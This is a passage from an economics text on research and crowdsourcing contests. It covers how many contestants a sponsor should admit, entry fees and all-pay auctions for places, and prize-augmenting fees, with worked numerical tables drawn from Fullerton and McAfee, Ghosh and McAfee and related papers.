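Fullerton and McAfee's theorem covers this case. Rank the firms from the lowest cost to the highest, and suppose the sponsor admits them in that order and charges all of them what the weakest entrant expects to earn. After each admission, divide the weakest entrant's cost by the average cost of everyone admitted so far:

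ncₙ/(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ).

If this ratio never falls as n rises, two firms supply any given amount of research at the lowest net cost to the sponsor. The condition holds when all firms have the same cost or when costs rise in equal steps. In their published abstract, Fullerton and McAfee describe two as the best number "for a large class of contests".

The condition can fail when one firm has much lower research costs than a group of similar rivals. Suppose the leader pays 1 for a unit of research and every other firm pays 1.5. The ratio falls from 1.2 with two firms to 1.125 with three. The table again assumes that f is 5 and the sponsor wants 100 units.

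| Firms | Prize needed | Fee | Research costs | Entry costs | Leader's rent after the fee | Sponsor's net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 35 | 120 | 10 | 50 | 180 |
| 3 | 200 | 7.5 | 125 | 15 | 37.5 | 177.5 |
| 4 | 183.3 | 1.1 | 127.3 | 20 | 31.8 | 179.1 |

The third firm adds 10 to research and entry costs but reduces the leader's rent by 12.5, so the sponsor saves 2.5. Total surplus would still be higher with two firms, since the leader's rent is only a transfer from the sponsor. If f were above 7.5, the sponsor would also prefer two firms, even though the ratio falls.

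### Which firms to admit

So far we have assumed that the sponsor knows every firm's costs. In practice, a firm usually knows much more about its own costs than the sponsor does, and any firm that wanted a place in the contest could claim to be efficient.

A fixed entry fee might keep out the weaker firms, because they expect to earn less. But Giebe (2010), in *Innovation Contests with Entry Auction*, points out that the sponsor would need a lot of information to set the fee. In the example with identical firms, the sponsor could charge 45 for each of two places. If it misjudged the firms' entry costs and charged 50, no firm would enter.

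Free entry doesn't always select the best firms either, even if the firms know each other's costs. Suppose the prize is 200, entering costs 48, and two firms with a unit cost of 1 have already entered. Each expects to make 2 after paying the entry cost. A third firm with a unit cost of 0.7 would expect to make 46.4 before paying the entry cost, which is less than 48, so it stays out although it is the most efficient of the three. Fullerton and McAfee show that there is a limit to how much more efficient the excluded firm can be, and that this limit shrinks as the number of entrants grows. Its costs can be at most a third lower than an entrant's when there are two entrants, and at most about 5% lower when there are five.

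Auctioning the places seems a better solution. The sponsor announces that it will admit two firms, and the bids determine the fee. If more efficient firms expect larger profits and therefore bid more, the auction also selects the most efficient ones.

### Why ordinary auctions can fail

In a uniform-price auction for two places, the two highest bidders get in and both pay the third-highest bid. If a place had a fixed value to each firm, each firm should bid that value. But the value of a place in a tournament depends on who gets the other one, so a firm has to think about when its bid would determine whether it gets in.

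A small change in a firm's bid affects whether it enters only if the firm is tied with the best firm left out. If more efficient firms bid more, the other entrant must then be more efficient than this one. A firm should therefore bid what a place would be worth to it as the weaker of the two entrants. With cost c against a rival's cost c₁, it expects a rent of W(c₁/(c₁ + c))² − f, which depends on the two costs only through their ratio.

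Suppose W is 200, f is 5, and costs are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 2. If a firm with a cost of 0.2 only just gets in, its rival's cost is between 0 and 0.2. If a firm with a cost of 2 only just gets in, its rival's cost is between 0 and 2. In both cases the rival's cost is on average half the firm's own, and the firm expects to make 22.7 before its entry cost. Both firms would therefore bid 17.7, and their bids wouldn't show which one has the lower cost.

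Fullerton and McAfee work out when a uniform-price auction selects the right firms. Let H(c) be the share of firms with costs below c, and h(c) the density of firms at c. The auction works if c·h(c)/H(c) falls as c rises. When costs are spread evenly from 0 to 2, this expression equals 1 at every cost, so the auction fails. When costs are spread evenly from 1 to 2, the expression falls and the auction works. A firm with a cost of 1.2 then bids 40.7, because any firm that beats it must have a similar cost, while a firm with a cost of 2 bids only 31.5.

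The expression can also rise. Suppose most firms have costs near 1 and a few are far more efficient. An ordinary firm that only just gets in will probably face another ordinary firm, so a place is worth nearly a quarter of the prize to it, before the entry cost. An exceptionally efficient firm that only just gets in must face an even more efficient one, and may be far behind it. The ordinary firm would then want to bid more than the efficient one, which contradicts the bidding rule's assumption that more efficient firms bid more. In that case, no equilibrium can select the right firms.

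In a discriminatory-price auction, each successful bidder pays its own bid. A firm still gains a place by bidding slightly more only when it would otherwise have tied with the best firm left out. So the same calculation applies, and Fullerton and McAfee show that this auction also fails when a place in a tie is worth no more to an efficient firm than to a weaker one.

The problem is worse when firms differ in what they have already invented. In the appendix's example, two firms enter and a unit of research costs a tenth of the prize. A leader whose design is better than about 70% of possible designs does no more research. If the leader's design is better than about 90%, its rival stops too, since another draw would have less than a one-in-ten chance of beating it. When a firm with an excellent design only just gets into the contest, its rival has a better one and neither will do more research.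 A place is worth nothing to that firm because it is certain to lose.

McAfee (1999) illustrates the same difficulty in *Four Issues in Auctions and Market Design* with radio licences. A government sells three licences in a market that can support only two companies, so the weakest of the three buyers will go out of business. A company that ties with the best excluded bidder would be the weakest buyer, and would rather not have a licence. This reasoning leads every company to bid zero. But if they all bid zero, any of them could get a licence for a tiny amount and might survive, so bidding zero isn't an equilibrium. McAfee concludes that every equilibrium of the standard auctions is inefficient here, so the best companies sometimes fail to get a licence.

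### Making the losers pay

Fullerton and McAfee propose an all-pay auction for places in the tournament. The highest bidders enter, and the sponsor immediately pays each of them an interim prize, K. The entrants then do their research and compete for W.

In this auction a firm pays its bid whether or not it wins a place, so it raises its bid as long as the better chance of a place is worth the extra money. The gain from outbidding a slightly stronger firm is the probability that doing so decides who gets in, times the value of a place in that case, including K. A firm's equilibrium bid is the sum of these gains over all the firms weaker than itself. A more efficient firm has more firms below it, so it bids more as long as every gain is positive.

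In the uniform-price auction, a firm bids what a place would be worth to it if it tied with another firm, and that value may be no higher for a more efficient firm. In the all-pay auction, that value only has to be positive for more efficient firms to bid more, provided that a more efficient firm also gains more than a less efficient one from a place against the same rivals. Otherwise it might have reason to bid like the less efficient firm. In this model, the more efficient firm always gains more.

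The firms whose costs are spread evenly from 0 to 2 would all have bid 17.7 in the uniform-price auction. If five of them compete for two places in an all-pay auction, their bids are as follows.

| Unit cost | Chance of a place | Bid if K = 0 | Bid if K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95% | 16.8 | 26.3 |
| 0.6 | 65% | 11.6 | 18.1 |
| 1.0 | 31% | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 1.8 | 0.4% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The auction now ranks the firms correctly. Without the payment to entrants, the five firms pay a total of 35.5 on average. If each entrant receives 10, the bids total 55.5 on average and the sponsor pays the two entrants 20, so it still keeps 35.5. Fullerton and McAfee prove that the payment to each entrant, K, never changes the sponsor's expected net cost, because the firms' total bids rise on average by as much as the sponsor pays out. They also prove that the all-pay auction costs the sponsor the same on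 average as a uniform-price auction whenever the uniform-price auction works.

The sponsor needs K for cases like the radio licences, where a place may be worth nothing to the weakest entrant. Without K, firms of different quality might all bid zero. A small K makes a place worth having, so the bids again rank firms by quality. If the weakest entrant must also pay an entry cost and has no hope of winning, K must be large enough to cover that cost.

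In this auction, a firm with a unit cost of 0.6 pays 11.6 and has a 35% chance of getting nothing for it. McAfee wrote in 1999 that he knew of nobody using all-pay auctions in practice. Giebe suggests that ordinary procurement may already contain something similar, because firms spend money on detailed proposals or prototypes in the hope of making a shortlist, and the unsuccessful ones don't get it back. If the most able firms produce the best proposals, this process can select them. But the sponsor doesn't receive the money firms spend this way. In the example with identical firms, two contestants are cheaper than five only because the sponsor collects 90 in fees. If the firms spent that 90 on proposals instead, the sponsor would pay 200, unless the proposals themselves were worth something to it.

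The auction also relies on what the firms learn about each other after entering. Suppose two firms each have a unit cost of 1. If one believed the other's cost was 0.5, it would do 44 units of research instead of 50. A firm might therefore bid high to look stronger than it is. Giebe notes that Fullerton and McAfee rule this out by assuming that the entrants learn each other's true costs before they start work. He considers the assumption reasonable when firms know each other well enough to judge a rival's strength once they know who it is.

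The sponsor can run the all-pay auction without knowing the distribution of costs, though the bidders need to know it to calculate their bids. But the sponsor must choose the prize before it sees the bids. A prize of 200 produces 100 units of research from two firms with a unit cost of 1, but only 80 if their costs turn out to be 1.25. The sponsor also needs some idea of how costs vary to know whether two firms are enough, since a third can be worth admitting when one firm has much lower costs than the others.

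### If firms can't pay the full fee

The case for two contestants depends on collecting nearly all of the fee. With identical firms and a target of 100 units, three firms cost the sponsor 115. Two firms cost 200 minus their fees, so they are cheaper only if each pays more than 42.5 of a possible 45. If each firm could pay only 20 in advance, two would cost 160 and the sponsor would do better with three. If the sponsor could collect no fees, it would choose free entry.

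A fee of 45 is also harder on cautious firms and firms short of cash than the small fee in Taylor's tournament. Each of the two firms spends 100, including the fee, for an even chance of winning 200. Under free entry, a firm that doesn't win loses only 25.

### Depending on two firms

With only two contestants, the sponsor has no competition if either drops out. Suppose each firm has a 10% chance of going bankrupt or abandoning the project before it does any research. The chance that fewer than two firms remain is 19% with two entrants and less than 0.1% with five. Giebe warns that firms, including strong ones, might also leave after seeing who else got in. He suggests a larger prize or payments to entrants to keep them in, but both reduce what the sponsor saves.

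Two firms may also find it easier to agree not to compete. If each did one unit of research for the prize of 200, each would expect to keep 99 after research costs, instead of 50. In a single contest this agreement is hard to sustain, because a firm that secretly did 13 units would expect to make about 173. But the same two defence contractors may meet in one contest after another. If cheating ended the agreement for good, both would keep to it as long as they valued each contest at least 60% as much as the one before. Five firms competing for 125 would have to value each contest at least 76% as much, so their agreement would be harder to sustain. Fullerton and McAfee's theorem assumes that the entrants always compete.

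### When each firm brings something different

In Fullerton and McAfee's model, the first two firms can do any amount of research at a unit cost no higher than a third firm's. A third firm therefore adds a fixed cost but contributes nothing that the first two couldn't produce by doing more research. Giebe argues that this explains the result.

He changes the model so that each firm starts with some knowledge, equivalent to a number of free draws, and all firms pay the same price for further draws. Suppose a draw costs 1, f is 5, the sponsor wants 100 draws in total, and each firm starts with 8 free draws. Each firm that enters saves the sponsor 8 and costs it 5, so the net cost with n firms is 100 − 3n, which is 94 with two firms and 85 with five. If each firm started with only 2 free draws, the net cost would be 100 + 3n, and two would again be the best number. Adding a firm therefore helps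 the sponsor only if the firm's existing knowledge is worth more than its entry cost. Giebe describes the benefit as the value of "a different approach or a second opinion".

When firms differ in starting knowledge, the sponsor must also leave the more able ones some rent, so it admits fewer firms than would maximise total surplus. In one of Giebe's examples, each firm starts with between zero and one free draw, with every amount equally likely. If there are 20 firms and entry costs 4% as much as a draw, the sponsor gains most by admitting 10, although admitting all 20 would maximise total surplus.

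Ordinary auctions can select the most able firms in Giebe's model. If the prize is large enough to keep every firm working, they all do enough research to reach the same total number of draws. A more able firm therefore has no better chance of winning, but it pays for fewer draws. The value of a place in the contest depends only on a firm's own ability, so more able firms bid more even in a uniform-price auction. Whether a sponsor needs Fullerton and McAfee's unusual auction thus depends on how the firms differ.

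Even if two is the right number of contestants, the two most efficient firms may not be the right pair. In 1401 Florence held a contest for the doors of its baptistery, and the judges thought the panels by the two finalists, Lorenzo Ghiberti and Filippo Brunelleschi, were equally good. Ghiberti won with the more traditional design. Ganuza and Hauk (2002) recall this contest in *Allocating Ideas*, where they study a sponsor that doesn't know which style it prefers until it sees the entries. Two firms each choose a conservative or a radical design, then decide how much work to put into it.

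Suppose there is an 80% chance that the sponsor will prefer the conservative style. If the weaker firm's costs are less than about 24% higher than its rival's, both firms choose the conservative style, and the sponsor doesn't see the alternative. If the gap is larger, the weaker firm avoids direct competition by choosing the radical style. (When the weaker firm's costs are more than about eight times as high, the stronger firm has a reason to copy the weaker firm's style, and both choose at random.) A sponsor who cares mainly about style may therefore want one efficient firm and one moderately inefficient one, although this pair will do less research in total.

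### Evidence from US Navy contracts

Bhattacharya (2021), in *An Empirical Model of R&D Procurement Contests*, estimated how the number of contestants affects research for the US Department of Defense. He used data from the Small Business Innovation Research programme, mainly from the Navy. Firms test an idea in the first phase, and about 40% of them go on to build a prototype in the second. At most one then gets a contract to deliver the product. According to his summary in Microeconomic Insights, the department pays for research in both phases, so in effect it subsidises the contestants instead of charging them.

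The Navy ran the programme in only one form, so Bhattacharya could not compare contests with different rules. Instead, he fitted a model of the firms' decisions to the data and simulated changes to the rules. In the simulations, inviting more firms to the later phases raised total surplus by 25%, because which projects would succeed was still very uncertain at that stage. But the department's own gain, after paying for the research, would be highest with about half as much competition as it has now.

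Fullerton and McAfee's sponsor also wants few contestants, but when firms are identical, its fee makes its own gain equal to total surplus, so the same number of contestants maximises both. In Bhattacharya's simulations, maximising the sponsor's gain and maximising total surplus require opposite changes. The design that maximised total surplus would give the winning firm the full value of its innovation and charge firms to take part, nearly doubling the surplus. Bhattacharya thinks such fees might be hard to introduce.

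## Taxing entry and paying the fee to the winner

Some contests already charge for entry. The John Lennon Songwriting Contest charged $30 a song in 2022, and the Eyelands short-story contest, which was free until 2016, now has a fee. *Contests with entry fees* (Duffy, Matros and Valencia, 2022) gives both as examples of organisers using fees to raise money. The sponsor also keeps the fee in Taylor's model and in Fullerton and McAfee's. Ghosh and McAfee asked what happens if the fee goes to the winner instead. They had in mind websites such as TopCoder and Stack Overflow, where most people choose not to contribute, although anyone may.

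### Entering without knowing who else will

Their model has n potential entrants, all equally able. (Elsewhere n counts the people who actually enter.) Each decides whether to enter and how good an entry to make, without knowing what the others have decided. An entry of quality q costs C(q). Even an entry of zero quality has a fixed cost, C(0) = f, because the entrant has to read and understand the task. The best entry wins W, which the sponsor keeps if nobody enters.

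As in the all-pay auction, entrants have to choose at random from a range of qualities. An entry at the bottom of that range loses to every other entry, so there is no point in spending anything on its quality. It costs f and wins only if the other n − 1 people all stay out. People enter with whatever probability p makes such an entry break even, so

W(1 − p)^(n − 1) = f.

An entry of quality q wins if no rival makes a better one. Let x be the chance that a given rival enters with quality above q. Every quality that people choose must be equally profitable, and the lowest yields no profit, so

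W(1 − x)^(n − 1) = C(q).

This equation gives the full distribution of qualities. An entry of the highest quality that anyone chooses is certain to win, so its cost equals the prize. Rents are zero, so the entrants' total costs equal, on average, what the sponsor pays. Hillman and Samet's all-pay auction with a minimum outlay has the same equilibrium, with money in place of quality. Ghosh and McAfee prove that this is the only equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy.

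Suppose there are two potential entrants, an entry of quality q costs 1 + q to produce, and the prize is 10. Each person enters 90% of the time and is equally likely to choose any quality from 0 to 9. Nobody enters 1% of the time, so the sponsor pays 9.9 on average. Of this, 1.8 covers the fixed cost of entering and 8.1 pays for quality. But the sponsor uses only the best entry, which has an expected quality of 5.67 if we count an empty contest as zero. The remaining 2.43 units of quality are in losing entries.

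### A bigger prize for the winner

Ghosh and McAfee first show that winner-take-all gives the highest expected quality of the best entry, provided that marginal cost divided by cost, C′(q)/C(q), does not rise with quality. They compare it with schemes that share the money among several ranks, cost the sponsor the same on average, never charge anyone and never pay a worse rank more than a better one. *Optimal Crowdsourcing Contests* (2011) reaches the same conclusion for a fixed number of contestants, and notes that TopCoder gave two-thirds of the money to the best submission and one-third to the second best.

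In the example, that split would cut the average quality of the best entry from 5.67 to 2.2. With 9.9 to share, the winner would get 6.6 and the loser 3.3. Both people would enter for certain, since even the loser's payment exceeds the cost of a minimal entry. But winning would be worth only 3.3 more than losing, so neither would go above a quality of 3.3. The drop is this large because there are only two contestants, so the second prize goes to whoever comes last.

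In their second theorem, the sponsor charges every entrant a fee and raises the prize enough to keep its average net payment unchanged. If C′(q)/C(q) falls as quality rises, a small fee makes the expected quality of the best entry higher than in a winner-take-all contest with free entry.

The fee acts like a higher entry cost, so people enter until W(1 − p)^(n − 1) equals f plus the fee. Every row of the table has the same average net payment by the sponsor, 9.9. In the first row, entrants each receive 1 from the sponsor instead of paying a fee.

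| Fee | Prize | Chance that each enters | Highest quality | Expected total quality | Expected best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 7.9 | 100% | 7.9 | 7.90 | 5.27 |
| 0 | 10 | 90% | 9 | 8.10 | 5.67 |
| 1 | 11.9 | 83% | 9.9 | 8.24 | 5.95 |
| 2 | 13.7 | 78% | 10.7 | 8.34 | 6.17 |

The sponsor announces the prize in advance, so the fees cover the increase only on average. With a fee of 1, the sponsor pays 10.9 after fees if one person enters and 9.9 if two do. It could instead promise the winner a basic prize plus whatever fees it collects, which would raise the expected best slightly, to 5.99.

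A fee has two opposing effects. Fewer people enter, which makes a poor result more likely. With a fee of 2, the best entry falls below a quality of 2 about 13% of the time, compared with 9% without a fee. But the fee also enlarges the prize, so those who enter aim higher, and the chance of a best entry above 8 rises from 19% to 35%. In this example, the second effect is larger.

A formula for the example shows where the gain comes from. For any fee that leaves the sponsor paying 9.9,

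expected best = (9.9 − 2p)(1 − p/3).

The first bracket is the total quality the money buys after entry costs. The second is the share of that quality in the best entry. Both brackets grow as p falls, because less money goes to entering and less goes to work that somebody else's entry makes useless.

Entrants earn no rent with or without the fee, so the sponsor's gain from the fee again equals the gain in total surplus. If each unit of quality is worth a fixed amount, free entry brings in too many contestants here by both measures.

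The fee raises the expected best by more when there are more potential entrants. With ten potential entrants and the same average payment of 9.9, free entry brings 2.3 entrants on average, and the expected best is only 4.65. A fee of 1 cuts the average number of entrants to 1.9 and raises the expected best to 5.18. The gain is about 0.53, compared with 0.28 when there are two potential entrants.

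### Why the cost of quality matters

Suppose somebody spends a little more on an entry of quality q. The sponsor benefits only if that entry turns out to be the best, which under free entry happens with probability C(q)/W. Another unit of quality costs C′(q). A unit of money spent at quality q therefore raises the expected best by

C(q)/(W · C′(q)).

Taking money from losers and giving it to the winner moves spending from poor entries to good ones. Under Ghosh and McAfee's condition, a dollar spent on good entries benefits the sponsor at least as much as a dollar spent on poor ones.

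When an entry of quality q costs 1 + q, high quality has a large advantage. Improving an entry by one unit costs 1 whatever its quality, but an entry of quality 0 is the best only 10% of the time, compared with 90% for an entry of quality 8.

With an exponential cost such as e^q, the advantage disappears. A better entry is more likely to win, but the cost of improving it rises in the same proportion, so money is equally effective at every quality. The fee then helps only because fewer people pay the cost of entering. Ghosh and McAfee say that their result on the best entry covers this case too, but the gain is tiny. With two potential entrants and an average payment of 9.9, the expected quality of the best entry is 1.808 without a fee and peaks at 1.817 with a fee of about 1.4. A fee of 10 lowers it to 1.74.

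When the condition fails badly, even a small fee can do harm. Suppose producing any quality up to 1 costs about 1, and going beyond 1 is prohibitively expensive. Translating a short notice might be like this, since a competent version is easy and nobody can do much better. Every entry is then worth about 1, so the sponsor cares only whether somebody enters. A fee of 2 raises the chance that nobody enters from 1% to about 5%, and the expected quality of the best entry falls from 0.99 to 0.95.

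The result also requires that the sponsor can move the reward from one contestant to another. Many websites reward contributors with attention, and hiding the second answer doesn't give the first any more of it. Suppose the best answer always receives attention worth 10, and the site decides how much the other answer gets. If the site hides the other answer, the outcome is the same as in the free-entry example, with an expected best of 5.67. Giving it attention worth 1 compensates for the effort of a minimal answer, so both people contribute and the expected best rises to 6. Giving it 3 narrows the gap between first and second, and the expected best falls to 4.67. Ghosh and McAfee conclude that such a site should give every rank but the last as much attention as it can, and the last only enough to compensate for the effort of the poorest contribution.

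### A fee when entrants have rents

The fee works differently when a fixed group of contestants expects to make money. Duffy and colleagues study a lottery contest in which the sponsor keeps both the contestants' bids and their fees. If all n contestants enter for a prize of W, each expects to gain W/n² before the fee, so any fee up to that amount adds to the sponsor's income without keeping anyone out. With three contestants and a prize of 100, each bids 22.2 and expects to gain 11.1. A fee of 11.1 per contestant raises the sponsor's income from 66.7 to 100. At any higher fee, contestants start to stay out some of the time, and the sponsor's income falls.

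In Ghosh and McAfee's model, entrants expect no profit, so even the smallest fee reduces entry. They remark that a tax would be unsurprising if everyone were certain to take part, because the sponsor could collect some of the contestants' profits without losing any contestants. With free entry, a tax can benefit the sponsor only by improving how the contestants spend their money.

An entry fee can both limit entry and add to the prize. Fu and Lu (2006), in *Contest Design and Optimal Endogenous Entry*, model a sponsor with a fixed budget who can add to it by charging fees or use it to subsidise entry. They find that when entry has a fixed cost, the contest that produces the most effort attracts exactly two contestants. For example, suppose a lottery contest has a budget of 125 and an entry cost of 5. Under free entry, five people enter and supply 100 units of effort in total. If the sponsor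 charges each entrant 52.5 and adds the fees to the prize, only two people enter, because a third would lose by joining. They compete for 230 and each supply 57.5 units of effort, for a total of 115.

The sponsor still contributes only 125, and the extra 15 units of effort are what the other three people would have spent on entering. The fee takes the two contestants' rent and puts it into the prize, where it pays for effort. (If entering cost more than 31.25, even two contestants would need a subsidy.)

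The sponsor in Fu and Lu's model is certain to get two contestants, but in Ghosh and McAfee's model nobody coordinates entry, and a higher fee makes it more likely that no one enters.

### The best entry or all the entries

Some sponsors, such as question-and-answer sites, may benefit from several good entries as well as one excellent one. Ghosh and McAfee therefore also look at average quality, counting anyone who stays out as zero. This average is total quality divided by the number of potential entrants, so it rises whenever total quality does.

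If each unit of quality costs the same, a small fee raises both the total quality and the best quality, as in the earlier table. If costs are exponential, whether a small fee raises the total depends on the budget. The next table shows both cases for two potential entrants and a cost of e^q.

| Sponsor's average payment | Policy | Expected best | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Subsidy of 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
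| 1.5 | Neither | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 1.5 | Fee of 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 9.9 | Subsidy of 1 | 1.78 | 2.93 |
| 9.9 | Neither | 1.81 | 2.81 |
| 9.9 | Fee of 1 | 1.82 | 2.71 |

With the small budget, a fee improves both the best entry and the total. With the large one, a fee slightly improves the best entry but lowers the total, and a subsidy does the reverse. A large prize pushes entrants into the range where further quality is expensive. Raising an entry from 2 to 3 costs 12.7, while raising one from 0 to 1 costs only 1.7, so money spent on attracting another modest entry adds more to the total than money spent on improving a good one.

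However, the subsidy doesn't improve the typical entry. With the large budget, the entries people actually make average 1.56 without a subsidy and 1.46 with one. The total rises only because both people enter every time. The higher "average" is therefore not a reason to subsidise if a site wants readers to find a good answer whichever one they open.

### How large a fee

Ghosh and McAfee's theorem covers only small fees, but the example can be worked out for fees of any size. The sponsor's average payment is still 9.9, and an entry again costs 1 + q.

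| Fee | Prize | Chance that each enters | Chance that nobody enters | Highest quality | Expected best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.7 | 78% | 5% | 10.7 | 6.17 |
| 10 | 26.1 | 58% | 18% | 15.1 | 7.06 |
| 100 | 136.8 | 26% | 54% | 35.8 | 8.56 |
| 1,000 | 1,104.6 | 9% | 82% | 103.6 | 9.41 |

As the fee rises, the expected quality of the best entry keeps rising towards 9.9, the quality that the sponsor's money would buy if none of it went on entry costs or losing entries. With a fee of 1,000, usually nobody enters, but occasionally one person does and produces something extraordinary.

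Few sponsors would want this. A railway that needs one reliable locomotive gains little from an 18% chance of an exceptional one. Suppose the sponsor can use only an entry with a quality of at least 5. A modest fee of 2 raises the chance of getting such an entry from 64% to 66%, but a fee of 10 lowers it to 62% and a fee of 100 lowers it to 40%.

Large fees also expose entrants to heavy losses. Someone who makes a nearly perfect entry and still loses is out of pocket by almost the whole prize, which is 10 under free entry, 26 with a fee of 10 and 137 with a fee of 100. If both people enter at a fee of 100, they pay the sponsor 200 and the winner gets 137, so the sponsor makes 63 from a contest it was supposed to fund. Contestants might reasonably suspect such a sponsor of encouraging too many people to enter.

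Entrants with limited money can't pay a large fee and also do the work. Under free entry, a person with 20 to spend could afford any quality worth choosing, since the highest costs 10. After paying a fee of 10, the same person could reach a quality of only 9, well below the 15.1 that the best-funded rival might produce.

Other writers on contests find that the most a contestant can lose determines the fee. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Prize and Punishment*, let the sponsor combine prizes and penalties in any way when contestants privately know their own abilities. They find that no contest is optimal, because raising the penalties keeps bringing total effort closer to an upper bound that it never reaches. *Optimal Contests with Negative Prizes* limits what each contestant can lose, and the best entry fee always equals that limit. Weak contestants still enter, because the sponsor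 also sets a minimum standard and pays everyone something if nobody meets it.

The best fee need not be so extreme when the sponsor can only charge everyone the same amount and add it to the prize. Hammond, Liu and colleagues (2019) study this policy in *Enhancing Effort Supply with Prize-Augmenting Entry Fees*, using an all-pay auction with private abilities. The fee keeps some people out but can make the others work harder, and they find that total effort is highest when the fee is above zero but finite. Duffy and colleagues report that in the 2019 study's two-player laboratory contests, this fee produced more effort than no fee or a fee three times as large.

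A sponsor who can tell the losers apart may not want to charge them all. Liu and Lu (2023), in *Optimal orchestration of rewards and punishments in rank-order contests*, find that a sponsor gets the most effort by giving the whole prize to the best performer and penalising at most one person, the worst performer among all potential contestants. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal prize allocation in contests*, let penalties depend on effort as well as rank. Everyone except the winner then pays towards the winner's prize only if the winner's effort passes a threshold.

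All these results assume that contestants don't mind risk. With a fee of 100, someone who makes a minimal entry pays 101 for a 74% chance of 136.8. That is a fair bet, and a cautious person would refuse it. In Duffy and colleagues' experiment with 120 students, those who described themselves as more willing to take risks entered more often and bid more. The less willing cut their bids more sharply as the fee rose. Limited wealth can't explain these differences, because the experimenters gave the students enough to cover each fee and still bid more than the prize.

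People may also dislike losing more than they like winning the same amount. Ryvkin and Wu (2026), in *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion*, study contestants who feel a disappointing result as a loss compared with what they might have won. If someone wins an extra amount d with probability P, the chance is worth only

[P − θP(1 − P)] · d,

where θ measures the strength of this feeling. When θ is 1.5, a 10% chance of winning is worth less than nothing, even before the contestant has paid for anything. In the free-entry example, someone who makes a minimal entry wins exactly 10% of the time, so a person with this attitude would not make one even if it cost nothing.

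In Ryvkin and Wu's model, the sponsor wants as much effort as possible but doesn't know exactly how costly effort is. The sponsor should give equal prizes to everyone except the person who comes last. That person should get nothing when loss aversion is moderate but should be paid too when it is strong, which is the opposite of charging the losers. Even with that payment, some people stay out, and the stronger the loss aversion, the fewer enter. The model doesn't allow fees, so it doesn't show how large a fee loss-averse contestants would accept.

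## Shortlists when ability can be observed

A sponsor who already knows how good the contestants are can choose who competes without using a fee or an auction like Fullerton and McAfee's. In some contests, the sponsor gets more effort by leaving out the best contestant.

### Leaving out the strongest contestant

Suppose three firms lobby for a licence in an all-pay auction. They value it at 100, 50 and 49, and everybody knows these values. In *Rigging the lobbying process*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) showed that a politician who wants as much money as possible may do best to exclude the firm that values the licence most.

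With all three firms present, the second firm never bids more than 50, because the licence is worth only 50 to it, so the strongest firm never needs to bid more either. In equilibrium, the strongest firm is equally likely to bid any amount from 0 to 50, and its average bid is 25. If the second firm bids b, it wins with probability b/50, so its expected winnings are b and it breaks even on average. It is therefore willing to bid any amount from 0 to 50. Half the time it bids nothing, and otherwise it is equally likely to bid any amount in that range, so its average bid is 12.5.

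The strongest firm then wins with probability 1/2 + b/100 when it bids b. That chance is worth 50 + b, so the firm expects a net gain of 50 whatever it bids. The third firm would have to beat both of the others and would lose money on any bid, so it bids nothing. Total bids average 37.5.

If the politician excludes the strongest firm, the other two are almost equal. The firm with a value of 50 is now equally likely to bid any amount between 0 and 49, and its average bid is 24.5. Its rival bids zero only 2% of the time and averages 24.0. Total bids rise to an average of 48.5.

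For any two firms with values v₁ and v₂, where v₁ is the larger, expected total bids are

v₂(v₁ + v₂)/(2v₁).

A larger v₁ lowers this total because it discourages the weaker firm. In the example, excluding the strongest firm raises total bids as long as that firm values the licence at more than about 53 and the third firm values it at more than about 41. If the third firm's value were only 30, exclusion would cut total bids from 37.5 to 24. The politician therefore has to know all three values.

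Exclusion also keeps the licence from the strongest firm, which values it most and would have won it three times in four. With that firm in the contest, the licence would have been worth 87.5 on average to the winner. Without it, the average falls to 49.5. The politician gains 11, while the firms together lose 49.

### Handicapping the strongest contestant

Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, pointed out that exclusion benefits the politician only because the prize must go to the highest bidder. Suppose instead that the strongest firm wins only if it beats every rival by a margin of just under 50. It adds that margin to each of its bids, and the other firms bid as before. It still wins three times in four, but its average bid rises to nearly 75, which brings the total to almost 87.5. The firm loses nearly all of the 50 it would otherwise have kept, and the licence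 goes to the same firms as before.

The politician could do even better by giving the licence to the strongest firm only if it bids almost 100. But then no other firm would bid, and, as Gale and Stegeman note, the payment would look like a bribe.

Che and Gale (2003), in *Optimal Design of Research Contests*, also recommend a handicap for research contests. In their model, the buyer can't verify effort or quality and can't collect money from the suppliers in advance, which rules out the entry fees that Fullerton and McAfee relied on. Che and Gale find that the best contest, among a large class, is an auction in which two suppliers develop their designs and then each name the prize they want. If the suppliers differ, the buyer should handicap the most efficient one. An earlier version with the same title, Che and Gale (2000), specifies that the buyer should invite the two most efficient suppliers.

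An example shows why two firms can be enough even without fees. Suppose a design of quality x is worth x to the buyer and costs x²/200 to develop, and neither firm sees the other's design. In equilibrium, each firm is equally likely to choose any quality from 0 to 100, and it asks for half of what its design is worth. A design of quality 60 costs 18 to develop and sells for 30 if it wins, which happens 60% of the time, so the firm breaks even on average.

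The buyer takes the offer with the larger gap between value and price, and gains 33.3 on average. With three firms the average gain falls to 30, and with ten to 26.3, because firms facing more rivals more often settle for cheap, poor designs. With two firms, the auction also beats the best fixed prize here, which is 32 and leaves the buyer with 32.

### What a place on the shortlist reveals

So far the contestants have known each other's strength, but more often each contestant knows only their own. The organisers of RoboMaster, a robotics competition for university teams, choose teams based on their résumés and announce how many applied and how many got in. A team that gets in therefore learns something about its rivals.

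Three papers study how long the shortlist should be when the sponsor can observe ability: *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022), *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), and *When Everyone Can Submit* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). In all three, N people register for free, the sponsor shortlists the n most able, and the finalists compete in an all-pay auction. Effort is easier for people with more ability.

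| Paper | What the sponsor sees | What finalists learn | Objective | Best shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, 2022 | Everyone's rank | That they are finalists | Anything that rises with each person's effort | Everyone |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Everyone's ability | That they are finalists | Highest individual effort | Two, with one prize |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Everyone's ability | That they are finalists, and the ability of the best person left out | Highest individual effort | Two, with one prize, when N is large |

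The first two papers reach opposite answers, although finalists have the same information in both and the 2022 objective includes the 2025 one. The answers differ because of a step in how finalists work out their chances.

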